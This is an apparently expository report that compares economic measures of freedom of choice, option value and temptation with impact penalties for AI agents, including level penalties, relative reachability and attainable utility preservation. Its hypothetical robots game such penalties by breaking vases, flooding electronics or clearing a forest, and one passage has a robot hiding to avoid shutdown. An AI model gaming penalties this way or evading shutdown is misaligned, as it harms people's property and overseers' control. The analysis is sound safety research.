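In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) describes a graduate who becomes a civil engineer. The usual economic evaluation considers only the job she takes, so it gives the same result whether she chose from a wide range of careers or had no other job open to her. Research on freedom of choice tries to measure what the other careers were worth to her. Those careers are unused options, and an agent penalized for each one would be better off without them.

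### Counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, began with three conditions for ranking menus by the freedom they offer:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom, whatever the options are.
- Strict monotonicity: adding a second option to a menu of one increases freedom.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus, or taking the same option away from both, doesn't change how they rank.

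Only one transitive ranking meets all three. Under that ranking, a menu with more options offers more freedom, and menus with equally many options tie.

The proof starts with a tie between a menu with only a bus and a menu with only a tram. Adding a bicycle to both preserves the tie, so {bus, bicycle} ties with {tram, bicycle}. In the same way, {tram, bicycle} ties with {tram, taxi}, so {bus, bicycle} ties with {tram, taxi}, even though they share no options. Repeating these steps shows that all menus of the same size tie. A larger menu always ranks above a smaller one, because {bus, bicycle} ranks above {bus} and adding the same options to both preserves the order.

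The theorem determines how menus rank but not the numerical value of each. Both the number of reachable states and its logarithm, which is empowerment in a deterministic environment, give this ranking. With either measure, the agent gains the same amount from destroying any option on a given menu, so it starts with whichever unused option is easiest to destroy.

Foster traced the result mainly to indifference between no-choice situations. Suppose adding a second option only has to leave freedom no lower, and adding the same option to two menus can turn a strict ranking between them into a tie but never reverse it. Then the only possible rankings count options up to some cap and ignore the rest. With a cap of 10, an agent with 12 options would have to destroy three before its penalty fell, and an agent with 50 would have to destroy 41. The cap would protect most vases in a well-stocked room,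 but it would also let the robot carry in a bucket of water without raising its penalty.

### Trivial options and near-duplicates

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting options a "naive principle," but it remains in use. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) uses menu size as one way to compare people's freedom and power under different rules for voting or assigning goods.

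Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores what people want. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) quotes his example, in which he wants to take a short walk home from the office. In one case he may only hop home on one leg, and in the other he may only walk. Each case offers one option, so counting gives them equal freedom, which Sen called absurd. Someone who can already walk home also gains little freedom from permission to hop.

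A trivial option adds as much to the agent's penalty as a dangerous one. The agent might begin by removing options nobody would miss, which does no harm in itself but doesn't make the vase safer. If the penalty uses a plain count of options, breaking the vase lowers it by the same amount however many trivial options are already gone. If it uses the logarithm of the count, breaking the vase lowers it by more after trivial options are removed, because each remaining option is a larger share of the total.

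Counting also gives full weight to near-duplicates. Pattanaik and Xu raised this problem with cars that differ only in color, as Basteck and Lojkine report. A traveler who can take the train or a blue car gains little from also having a red car, but the count rises from two to three. If a robot plans to take the train and is penalized for each available option, it avoids twice as much penalty by burning down a garage with both cars inside as it would with one, even though the second car adds almost nothing to what it can do.

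### Replies based on preference

The simplest way to bring in preferences is to value a menu by its best option, which economists call indirect utility. This removes the penalty on unused options, because they don't change the value of the best one.

Suppose the robot's own task reward decides which option is best, and the robot uses that option at every step. If the option yields a reward of u, the penalty is βu and the robot keeps (1 − β)u. As long as β is below 1, the robot loses reward by destroying its best option and doesn't reduce the penalty by destroying any other. But the penalty multiplies all the robot's rewards by the same positive number, so the robot behaves as it would have without the penalty.

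Some economists use the count only to break ties between menus whose best options are equally good. Foster shows how to turn this rule into a single score. With three options in the world, the score is 3 times the number of them that the menu's best option equals or beats, plus the size of the menu. The full menu scores 12. Without its best option it scores 8, and without either of the others it scores 11. So even as a tie-breaker, the count gives the agent a reason to destroy options it doesn't use.

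A safety designer may care more about the worst option than the best. Foster points out that a person would judge a menu by its worst option if a mortal enemy were going to choose from it. A designer who distrusts a robot could likewise penalize it for the greatest harm it is able to do. Suppose flooding the electronics counts as 100 and breaking a vase as 10. A robot with a full bucket gets a penalty of 100, and breaking the vase wouldn't lower it. Getting rid of the water would lower the penalty to 10, and the quickest way to do that may be to pour the water over the electronics. Giving more weight to worse harms increases the robot's incentive to remove the worst option, including by exercising it.

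Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed consulting the preferences that reasonable people might have in the agent's position. They call an option significant if at least one such person would strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu. Adding an option should increase freedom if the option is significant and otherwise leave freedom unchanged.

Barberà and colleagues show that these two principles conflict with indifference between no-choice situations. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking home to hopping. Adding walking to a menu of only hopping increases freedom, so {walk, hop} beats {hop}. Adding hopping to a menu of only walking leaves freedom unchanged, so {walk, hop} ties with {walk}. But {walk} must tie with {hop}, since neither offers a choice, so {walk, hop} must also tie with {hop}, which contradicts the first step.

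Pattanaik and Xu later studied a ranking that counts only the options that some reasonable person would rank best. If a designer penalized a robot in proportion to that count, the robot could lower its penalty by gaining an option. For example, if the robot has a saw, a knife and a pair of shears, and each is somebody's favorite, the count is three. If it then gains a laser cutter that everyone prefers to all of them, the count falls to one. The robot can now do more, but its penalty is a third of what it was. Removing an option can raise m under this measure, so the earlier removal condition doesn't cover it.

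The drop may make sense in a theory of freedom, since Sugden argued that a person with an obviously best option has less need to deliberate. But if a designer uses the measure to limit what a robot can do, the drop gives the robot a loophole.

### Essential options and diversity

In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu call an option essential if deleting it from the menu reduces freedom. A penalty based on essential options gives the agent no reason to delete just one inessential option. If a robot has two identical keys to a storeroom, neither is essential, so dropping one down a drain doesn't reduce the robot's penalty. Once one key is gone, the other becomes essential. A spare key therefore protects access to the storeroom only if the robot would lose more than it gained by destroying both.

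Puppe and Xu compare two menus by pooling the menus' options, finding which are essential in the pool, and counting how many of those each menu contributed. This avoids the laser-cutter loophole, because a menu never ranks below a smaller menu that it contains. But the rankings can run in a circle. In one of their examples, a menu of three options ranks above a menu of two others, which ranks above a menu containing only x, which ranks above the menu of three because adding x to the pool makes all three inessential. A level penalty needs one number for each menu, and no set of numbers can match a circular ranking.

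Other economists measured choice by the variety of options instead of their number. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing the ranges that menus cover. For example, a thermostat with settings of 18, 19, 20 and 30 degrees has a range of 12 degrees, measured from the lowest setting to the highest. Deleting 19 or 20 doesn't change the range, deleting 18 lowers it to 11, and deleting 30 lowers it to 2. An agent penalized for this range would therefore gain little or nothing by deleting near-duplicates, but it would gain a lot by deleting the most unusual option.

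Counting fails when the options form a continuum, such as all the ways to divide a sum of money between two goods. Barberà and colleagues describe a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu to rank such menus by volume, which is area when there are two goods. With 10 coins and two goods that cost 1 coin per unit, the affordable combinations form a triangle with an area of 50. With 5 coins, the area is 12.5. An agent penalized in proportion to this area, with no plans to spend its money, could throw away half its coins and cut its penalty by three quarters.

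### Flexibility when tastes may change

None of the measures so far explains why an option matters if nobody will use it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, answered that people may not know what they will want later. A person who chooses a menu today and an option from it tomorrow has a preference for flexibility if they always rank a menu at least as high as any smaller menu it contains.

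Kreps showed that, with one further condition, such a person ranks menus as if by the formula

V(A) = Σ pₜ · max uₜ(x)

where pₜ is the probability of taste t, uₜ(x) is what option x is worth under that taste, and the maximum runs over the options in menu A. In words, find the best option under each possible taste and average the results. The further condition concerns options that add nothing. If adding tea to a menu of coffee and cocoa makes no difference, adding tea to a menu of coffee, cocoa and water mustn't make a difference either.

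Suppose a kitchen robot can serve coffee (a), tea (b) or cocoa (c), and the designer values this menu by averaging the worth of the best drink under two equally likely future tastes. The drinks are worth 10, 6 and 1 under the first taste, and 2, 3 and 9 under the second. The best drinks are coffee at 10 and cocoa at 9, so the full menu is worth 9.5.

| Drink destroyed | Best left under first taste | Best left under second taste | Value of menu | Fall in Kreps's measure | Fall in the count |
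|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee (a) | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Tea (b) | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Cocoa (c) | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 | 1 |

The robot's job today is to make coffee, so it has a reason to keep the coffee but no use for the tea or cocoa. If the penalty is based on Kreps's measure, the robot gains most by destroying the cocoa, because cocoa protects best against a change of taste and so adds more to the penalty than tea does. If the penalty is based on the number of options, destroying either one would reduce it equally.

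With the earlier penalty weight of 0.1 and γ at 0.95, the robot avoids 1.9 points of penalty for each unit by which it permanently lowers the measure. Suppose it loses 1 point for each drink it destroys, and making coffee earns enough for it to keep the coffee. Under counting, the robot destroys both the tea and the cocoa. Under Kreps's measure, it destroys only the cocoa, for a net gain of 4.7 points. Tea is then the best remaining drink under the second taste, but it adds only 0.5 to the menu, so destroying it would avoid 0.95 points of penalty, less than the 1 point the robot would lose. The robot therefore destroys fewer drinks under Kreps's measure than under counting, but it still destroys the one people would most regret losing if their tastes changed.

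Attainable utility and POWER have much the same form as Kreps's formula, with reward functions in place of tastes, so the choice of tastes matters as much as the choice of reward functions did. If the designer knows nothing about future tastes and gives each drink an independent random value between 0 and 1, as in the POWER example, destroying any one of the three drinks lowers the menu's average value from 0.75 to 0.67. Destroying tea then counts the same as destroying cocoa again. Foster notes a similar result for Kenneth Arrow's measure of freedom, which can reduce to counting options when all preference orderings are equally likely.

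A person with fixed tastes might also want a larger menu in case something on it runs out. This reason for flexibility, which Barberà and colleagues also discuss, would change which drink the robot destroys. Suppose the first taste is certain, but each drink has an independent 10 percent chance of being unavailable tomorrow. The full menu is then worth about 9.55. Destroying the tea lowers that by 0.46, while destroying the cocoa lowers it by only 0.01. Tea is now the best backup, so the robot gains more by destroying it.

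Kreps's theorem derives a set of tastes from a person's ranking of menus, but many sets can produce the same ranking, so a designer can't learn the right tastes just by watching which menus people choose. If cocoa is worth 8.5 under the second taste instead of 9, the ranking stays the same, but destroying the cocoa lowers the menu's value by 2.75 instead of 3. The designer can tell from the ranking that the cocoa is the robot's best target, because destroying it leaves the worst of the three possible pairs, but can't tell how much the robot saves or whether the saving is worth the effort. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) considers choices among a richer set of menus and obtains uniqueness results that Kreps's model couldn't give. Its model also allows for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu.

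### The value of waiting before an irreversible choice

Flexibility can be valuable even to someone whose tastes never change, if they expect to learn some fact about the world before choosing. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) distinguishes this expectation from uncertainty about future tastes. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the theory of such learning for irreversible decisions.

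The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Clearing is permanent, but an owner who preserves the forest now can still clear it later. In the second of two periods, farmland is worth 140, while the forest will be worth either 320, perhaps because it contains valuable genetic information, or 60. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the two outcomes are equally likely, that clearing the forest at once earns an extra 60 in the first period, and that the standing forest earns nothing until the second.

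| Decision | If the forest proves valuable | If it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear it now | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Commit to preserving it forever | 320 | 60 | 190 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 320 | 140 | 230 |

An owner who compares only clearing and preserving would clear the forest, because clearing is worth 200 and preserving is worth 190. Waiting is worth 230 on average, because the owner can then keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it if it turns out to be ordinary.

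Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines *quasi-option value* as the gain from learning for someone who has postponed the project. An owner who waited and learned nothing would do best to preserve the forest, for an expected 190, so learning adds 40. This value is never negative, since the owner can ignore the information. The related measure in finance, due to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is 30 here because it compares waiting with the better of the two immediate commitments. Under Traeger's decision rule, the owner should clear now only if clearing is better than permanent preservation by more than the value of learning plus any value in being able to clear later without learning anything. Here clearing is better by only 10, while learning is worth 40 and delay alone is worth nothing, so the owner should wait.

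So the theory adds 40 to the value of keeping the forest, while a level penalty on the same option value subtracts from it. If a robot manages the forest, is rewarded with everything the forest and the farmland turn out to be worth, and is penalized β times the option value while the decision is open, then waiting is worth 230 − 40β to it. When β is above 0.75, that is less than 200, so the robot clears the forest at once. When β is 1, the penalty cancels the option value, and the robot compares 200 with 190, as the careless owner did. When β is 2, the robot acts as though waiting were worth only 150.

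This robot has the right reward, apart from the charge. A robot that cares only about farm income would clear the forest even without the charge, to earn the extra 60. Dixit and Pindyck advise investors to count a lost option as part of the cost of an irreversible investment. The level penalty makes losing the option a benefit. In their work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues instead reward an agent for what it could still do later.

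How much such a charge would distort a decision depends on the size of the option value, and the OECD found few estimates of it. In a study of Costa Rican forests, Erwin Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Jay Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, either immediately or after a year in which they could learn more. The compensation their answers implied for giving up the chance to learn was more than 75 percent of their average willingness to pay for the improvement.

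A designer may still have a good reason to penalize option value. Economists assume that whoever has the options will choose well among them, and a designer who doubts the robot's judgment may not want it to have the power to clear a forest. But the robot can end the penalty either by committing to preserve the forest forever, for an expected 190, or by clearing it, for 200, so it clears the forest.

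## People who pay to remove options they would not use

In Kreps's theory, and in the theory of waiting before an irreversible choice, losing an option never makes a person better off. Yet some people won't keep biscuits in the house, even if they are fairly sure they wouldn't eat them. Economists say a person has a *preference for commitment* if they strictly prefer a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. Such a person would want to remove an unused option even without a penalty for keeping it, because having it is already unpleasant.

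### The burger that stays on the plate rack

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who decides in the morning where to have lunch and decides at lunchtime what to order. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian meal, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. Their formula for what a menu A is worth to her in the morning is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

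where each maximum runs over all the options in A. The first function, u, is what an option is worth to her when it is the only one on the menu. The second, v, is how strongly it tempts her at lunchtime. She orders whatever has the highest u + v, which is a compromise between the two.

Suppose a salad has a u of 10 and a v of 1, and a burger has a u of 4 and a v of 6.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of menu | What she orders |
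|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 11 | 1 | 10 | Salad |
| Burger only | 10 | 6 | 4 | Burger |
| Both | 11 | 6 | 5 | Salad |

She orders the salad whether or not the burger is available, but the burger's presence lowers her utility by 5, the difference in v between the burger and the salad. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret this difference as the cost of self-control. In the morning she would pay up to 5 for a menu without the burger.

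An older model, published by Robert Strotz in 1955, explains commitment by a change of tastes. In the morning, the person expects to eat the burger at lunch but disapproves, so they choose a restaurant that doesn't serve it. Someone who expected to order the salad anyway would pay nothing to remove the burger. In their 2011 survey of this research, *Temptation*, Lipman and Pesendorfer show that Strotz's model is the limit of the newer one as temptation becomes too strong to resist.

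Gul and Pesendorfer derive their formula from four conditions on how a person ranks menus. Three are standard in the theory of choice under risk. The fourth, *set betweenness*, requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the two menus combined rank no higher than A and no lower than B. The lunch example meets this condition because the combined menu's value of 5 lies between 10 for the salad alone and 4 for the other menu. Someone who felt no temptation would value the combined menu at 10, since she could always order the salad.

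Set betweenness rules out a strict preference for flexibility. In the earlier kitchen example, coffee alone was worth 6 on average, cocoa alone 5, and the two together 9.5, because either might turn out to be the better drink. Under set betweenness, the pair couldn't be worth more than 6.

### The same form as a level penalty

The second term in the formula for U penalizes what the menu makes possible. If the task reward r is u + v, the penalty weight β is 1, and the option measure m is the highest v on the menu, then U is r − β · m, the level penalty from the start of the report. Here m is attainable utility for a single reward function, v, with only one choice left to make. The same removal condition also applies. Removing the burger lowers the diner's penalty by 5, and she gives up nothing by not eating it, so she removes it if doing so costs her less than 5.

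The diner can also avoid the penalty by ordering the most tempting thing on the menu, because the two v's then cancel and leave her with u. Suppose the burger's v is 8 instead of 6. Resisting it would leave her with 10 + 1 − 8, or 3, and eating it leaves her with 4, so she eats it. The salad-only restaurant would have given her 10, but if it was too far away, eating the burger is the best she can do. The robot with the distant cabinet was in a similar position when it broke the vase.

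The formula also counts only the most tempting option. If the original menu of salad and burger also includes fries, with a u of 3 and a v of 5, it is still worth 5, so she gains nothing by removing the fries alone. Removing the burger alone now gains her only 1, because the fries still tempt her. She has to remove both to get back to 10.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that two snacks may be harder to resist than one. Their example is a dieter who wants to eat broccoli and is tempted by chocolate cake and potato chips. In one version, each snack has its own temptation function, and having to resist each one lowers the menu's value. Broccoli alone is worth 3, broccoli with either snack is worth −1, and broccoli with both is worth −5. She eats the broccoli every time, but would pay 4 to remove one snack from the full menu and 8 to remove both.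 This breaks set betweenness, because the menu with both snacks is worse than either of the two menus it combines.

Attainable utility worked the same way in the room with three vases, where each vase had its own reward function.

In another version, the dieter doesn't know whether she will crave something sweet or something salty. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini combine the two ideas in the formula

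V(A) = Σ qᵢ · max [u(x) − cᵢ(x, A)]

where qᵢ is the probability that temptation takes form i, and cᵢ is the cost of choosing x when it does. To find that cost, take each temptation in turn, work out how far x falls short of the most tempting option on the menu, and add up the shortfalls.

When a dieter can't predict her temptations, removing an option she hopes not to use can backfire. Suppose the menu has broccoli, ice cream and low-fat frozen yogurt. She would rather eat the broccoli than the yogurt, but on a bad day the yogurt might keep her from eating the ice cream. She would be better off keeping the yogurt unless she could remove the ice cream too.

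### Regret over the option not chosen

A person may also want fewer options because they might learn after choosing that another option was better. Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, considers someone who reserves a table without knowing whether she will turn out to prefer beef or chicken, which are equally likely. If she prefers beef, beef is worth 4 to her and chicken 1; if she prefers chicken, beef is worth 2 and chicken 4. On average beef is worth 3 and chicken 2.5, so she orders beef. Half the time she finds that chicken would have been better by 2, and her regret is K times that difference, where K measures how strongly she feels regret. Her expected regret is therefore K, so the menu with both dishes is worth 3 − K and a menu with only beef is worth 3. She would pay up to K to keep chicken off the menu, though she never orders it.

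Sarver rewrites the value of a menu as

V(A) = (1 + K) · max E[u(x)] − K · E[max u(x)]

The first maximum is the best she can expect if she must choose before learning her tastes. The second term subtracts K times the average value of the best option under each taste. That average is Kreps's measure of flexibility.

In the kitchen example, coffee has the highest average worth, so a regretful person would choose it. She would gain nothing by removing the tea, which is never the best drink, but she would gain 3K by removing the cocoa. A robot penalized by Kreps's measure also gained most by destroying the cocoa. Because cocoa is sometimes the best drink, having it available is valuable to someone who can wait and choose later, but painful to someone who has to choose now.

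Unlike temptation, regret in Sarver's model never changes what the person orders, because the dish with the highest expected worth also has the lowest expected regret. The formula leaves out regret about having chosen the smaller menu, which Sarver covers in an extension of the model.

### Testing for people who expect to resist

People who fit Gul and Pesendorfer's model are hard to identify from their behavior, because a person who removes a temptation never has to face it, so nobody can tell whether they would have resisted. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, addressed this problem by sometimes giving people the choice they had asked to avoid.

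The experiment had 120 participants, in six sessions at New York University. Each wrote down an incredible or strange event from their life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The experimenter then looked at it in front of the group and acted surprised, to make people curious. In the main task, which was dull, participants watched a four-digit number that changed every second for 45 minutes. Five times, without warning, the computer asked for the last number they had seen. A correct answer earned $2. Anyone who read the story during the task received payment for only four of the five answers.

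Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access with the lower pay, and a choice between the two. Half the time, Toussaert gave participants the choice regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, she drew a menu at random, with better odds for the ones they had ranked higher. Participants also said whether they would pay up to 50 cents, or do up to ten extra minutes of work, to swap a lower-ranked menu for a higher one.

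Someone who expects to resist the story but finds resisting unpleasant should rank no access first, the choice second and guaranteed access last. Forty-three participants, or 36 percent, gave this ranking. About 8 percent would have given it if people had ranked the menus at random. Only 2.5 percent ranked no access first and the other two menus equal, as Strotz's model predicts for someone who is sure to give in.

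Some of the 43 may have been close to indifferent. Only 25 would pay anything to have no access instead of the choice, and the average amount across all 43 was 14 cents. When Toussaert reclassified everyone by what they would pay, the group shrank to 28 people, or 23 percent.

Of the original 43, 27 ended up with the choice anyway, and only one of them read the story. Of the 60 other participants who had the choice, 15 read it. Toussaert had also offered $2 for correctly guessing what another participant with the same ranking would do, and all but one of the 43 guessed that the person wouldn't read the story.

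A person might give the same ranking because they see a small chance of giving in, even if they don't find it hard to resist. In that case, people who thought they were more likely to read the story should have offered more to remove it, but they didn't. People who were interested in the story offered an average of 20 cents, and those who weren't offered 7. There was also some sign that resisting the story impaired performance. Fifty-two percent of people without access to it answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32 percent of those who had the choice. The gap was about the same size after adjusting for people's rankings and offers, but it was only marginally significant, and the experiment was too small to detect modest differences reliably.

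Toussaert lists other reasons for caution. Participants made all their decisions within two hours, which left little time for their preferences to change. The story was their only distraction, and the $2 loss gave them a clear reason to avoid it. In the same data, 41 people ranked having the choice first, compared with 54 who ranked no access first. So the experiment supports the claim that some people will give up a little to remove an option they wouldn't use, but the share could be quite different outside the laboratory.

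Other studies have found demand for commitment without separating people who would have resisted temptation from those who wouldn't. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by Marco Casari with people who had switched between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one. When they could bind themselves to the later payment for free, 61.5 percent did, compared with 17.9 percent when it cost $2. In a field experiment, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers a savings account that restricted withdrawals but paid the same interest as an ordinary one, and 28.8 percent took it.

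### Taxes on empty buildings

Property owners are sometimes charged for property they aren't using. In England, businesses pay a local tax, called rates, on the buildings they occupy, and owners can owe it on empty ones. Owners of empty property could once get 50 percent relief. *The Empty Property Rate and demand in the rating hypothesis*, part of the official rating manual, dates the end of that relief to 1 April 2008. According to the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Modernising Empty Property Relief* (2007), the full rate would apply after three months, or six for industrial property. The government wanted owners to re-use, re-let or redevelop their buildings, which would increase supply and lower rents.

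Suppose an owner expects an office to stand empty for ten more years, and the full charge is £10,000 a year. With a discount factor γ of 0.95 a year, the discounted charges total about £76,000 at the full rate and £38,000 at half. If demolition costs £50,000, it costs more than it saves at the half rate. At the full rate, it saves the owner money if the building would otherwise be worth less than about £26,000 to them, on the same discounted basis. Few buildings would be worth so little in a good market, but more could be in a recession.

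This worry predated the reform. In Hansard (1992), the record of debates and written answers in Parliament, the MP Tony Banks asked whether the government would stop owners from vandalizing their own empty buildings to avoid rates. Answering a similar question in Hansard (1993), the minister Robin Squire said he knew of cases where owners might have brought forward refurbishment or redevelopment to avoid rates, but of no owner who had made a building unusable simply for that purpose.

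When the Department consulted on the reform, many of those who commented on avoidance doubted that owners would wreck their own buildings, since the damage would make them harder to let or sell. Some acknowledged that avoidance had happened before, under different economic conditions. The Department concluded that it had received "no substantive evidence" that the risk was more than low.

Parliament had already given ministers a power to deal with the problem. Under one proposal, officials would value a damaged building as if it were in the same condition as when they last valued it. An owner who smashed the windows or took off the roof would then owe as much tax as before. But respondents pointed out that it would be hard to tell deliberate damage from neglect, an accident or ordinary building work, and the proposal exempted demolition that planning law permitted. The government put off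 making any rules until it had evidence of avoidance.

*Empty Property Business Rates* (Burt, 2008), a parliamentary motion, said that companies were profiting from "needlessly demolishing empty properties" whose owners couldn't afford the tax, but it gave no cases or figures. The responsible minister, John Healey, told Parliament that there was "no systematic evidence" of wholesale demolition, though local councils and the British Property Federation had supplied some examples (quoted in Place North West, *Boys, Redshaw prompt MP’s question on empty rates*). The official record supports the claim that the incentive existed and includes some reported cases, but it doesn't show how many buildings owners demolished because of the tax. An owner may also demolish an empty building because the site is worth more without it.

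Even an owner who demolished an office to escape the tax wouldn't have a preference for commitment in Gul and Pesendorfer's sense, because without the tax the owner would be glad to keep the option of renting it out. The diner, however, would want the burger removed even without a tax. The robot is closer to the owner in this respect, because its designer added the penalty and could take it away.

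The tax also differs from a level penalty in encouraging what the government wanted, because an owner can stop paying the empty rate by finding a tenant. A level penalty gives the robot a reason to break the vase, which the designer wanted to prevent, because breaking it removes the option being penalized.

### Who bears the cost and who loses the option

| Case | Who bears the cost of keeping the option | Who loses if it goes |
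|---|---|---|
| Diner picks a restaurant without burgers | The diner | At most the diner, at lunchtime |
| Participant gives up access to the story | The participant | Nobody else |
| Owner demolishes a taxed office | The owner | The owner, and anyone who would have rented it |
| Robot breaks a vase to lower its penalty | Nobody, though the robot's score falls | The vase's owner |

The diner's decision is sensible because she both suffers the craving and gives up the burger. In Strotz's model, somebody in a sense still loses, because the person who wants the burger at lunchtime doesn't get it. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences throughout, so removing the temptation makes her unambiguously better off.

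Deciding whether to remove an option is harder when it tempts some people and others enjoy it. Toussaert suggests that banning smoking in public places could help former smokers by making it easier to stay off cigarettes. But a ban also takes an option from smokers who don't want to quit, and their loss counts against the former smokers' gain.

The owner of the office pays the tax but also loses the building if it is destroyed. Respondents expected little vandalism because the owner would consider at least part of that loss. The robot doesn't bear the loss of the vase, and an intact vase doesn't burden anyone the way the craving burdens the diner.

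Gul and Pesendorfer's formula wouldn't discourage destroying other people's property either. It has no term for the other customers, so it gives the diner a value of 10 whether she walks to a restaurant that serves only salad or burns down the burger kitchen. An ordinary diner has many reasons outside the formula not to start a fire, but if a robot maximizes r − β · m(s), only what its designer put into r can discourage it from starting one.

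## Charging for levels, gains, losses or any change

A designer who doesn't want to reward the robot for breaking vases can change what the penalty measures. A level penalty depends on how much the robot can do now. A change penalty depends on how much that differs from what it could do in a comparison state, called the baseline. With a change penalty, the designer can choose whether losing an option lowers the penalty, raises it or has no effect on it.

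### One formula for several penalties

Krakovna and colleagues wrote the penalties they compared in one general form:

d = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(now))

Each x is something the agent might bring about. It is a state if the designer measures reachability, or success at a reward function if the designer measures attainable utility. Vₓ is the agent's score for x, wₓ is the weight on that score, and f determines which differences count. Krakovna and colleagues tried one f that counts only losses and another that counts losses and gains alike. A designer could also count only gains, or use the *signed* change, which penalizes the agent for gains and rewards it for losses. A level penalty is the signed version with a baseline of zero.

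Suppose the robot starts at its baseline and there is a single score. Breaking the vase lowers the score by 1, and carrying a bucket of water into the room raises it by 1.

| Penalty | Charge for a difference of D = baseline − now | Effect of breaking the vase | Effect of bringing in the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | the score now | Charge falls by 1 | Charge rises by 1 |
| Signed change | −D | Charge falls by 1 | Charge rises by 1 |
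| Gains only | max(−D, 0) | None | Charge rises by 1 |
| Losses only | max(D, 0) | Charge rises by 1 | None |
| Absolute change | \|D\| | Charge rises by 1 | Charge rises by 1 |

The first two penalties reward the robot for breaking the vase. A gains-only penalty gives it no reason to break or spare the vase, so it would still break one that stood in its path. A losses-only penalty protects the vase but doesn't discourage the robot from bringing in the water, which was the precaution the 2016 proposal was meant to provide. Only a penalty on absolute change discourages both breaking the vase and bringing in the water.

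The table holds for a robot that starts at its baseline. If the robot has already picked up a key and is penalized at every step for having more options than the baseline, it can end the penalty by dropping the key down a drain. Gains-only and absolute-change penalties both create this incentive when the robot has more options than the baseline.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

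Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts only losses:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s, |S| is the number of states, and R is reachability as defined earlier. The penalty is the average drop in how reachable each state is.

Krakovna and colleagues work through a case with two vases, which gives four possible states. If distance doesn't matter and the baseline has both vases whole, breaking one makes two of the four states unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2. Breaking both raises the penalty to 3/4. A simpler penalty, *unreachability*, measures only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the first vase breaks, so the robot gets no further penalty for breaking more vases.

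Relative reachability improves on this only partly. With many vases, breaking k of them makes a fraction 1 − 1/2ᵏ of the states unreachable. Breaking the first vase adds half of the largest possible penalty, the third adds an eighth, and the tenth adds about a thousandth. A robot that has already broken several vases therefore receives little extra penalty for breaking the rest.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, counts any change. Turner and colleagues define the penalty for taking action a in state s as

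Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under the i-th auxiliary reward function if it took action a now and acted as well as possible afterward. The agent's total reward is

r − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where λ is the penalty weight and Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), everything the agent could attain after doing nothing for one step.

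Suppose the room with three vases has the same three reward functions as before, one for each vase. With γ at 0.95, breaking a vase lowers one of the Q values from 20 to 1, and the scale is 60. At Turner and colleagues' default weight of 0.67, the robot loses about 0.21 points for breaking the first vase. The loss rises to 0.32 for the second and 0.64 for the third because the scale shrinks as the robot loses options. Under a level penalty on the same measure, the robot would have gained from breaking each vase.

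Turner and colleagues penalize gains to discourage a robot from avoiding shutdown, even though nobody minds if it becomes better able to do what people want. Suppose people are about to switch the robot off, and it can prevent this by hiding. Hiding leaves it with more options than being off, so a losses-only penalty doesn't apply. An absolute-change penalty does apply, and it counts all the options the robot would keep. It also penalizes a robot for switching itself off when it would otherwise have stayed on.

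### When signed changes add up to a level

A signed penalty subtracts reward when an agent gains options and gives it back when the agent loses them, so the agent can increase its reward by destroying options.

If the baseline is the starting state, or the state that inaction would have produced by now, the robot can't alter it, so the baseline's part of the sum is constant. In a task of fixed length, or one with no end, this constant doesn't affect which policy is best, leaving a level penalty with the same weight.

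Suppose the designer instead compares each state with the one before it. Write m₀, m₁, … for the option measure at successive steps. Without discounting, the charges over T steps are

β(m₁ − m₀) + β(m₂ − m₁) + … + β(m_T − m_{T−1}) = β(m_T − m₀)

because every value in between appears once with each sign. Carrying a bucket in and back out adds nothing, and only the final level matters. A robot that begins with three breakable vases and ends with none has collected 3β. At a weight of 2, with 1 point lost for each vase it breaks, it comes out 3 points ahead.

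If the robot discounts later rewards, the intermediate values no longer cancel exactly. The sum over an endless task equals a level penalty with weight β(1 − γ)/γ, plus a constant. At γ = 0.95 this weight is β/19, so a signed weight of 1.9 gives the same incentive as the level weight of 0.1 in the earlier examples.

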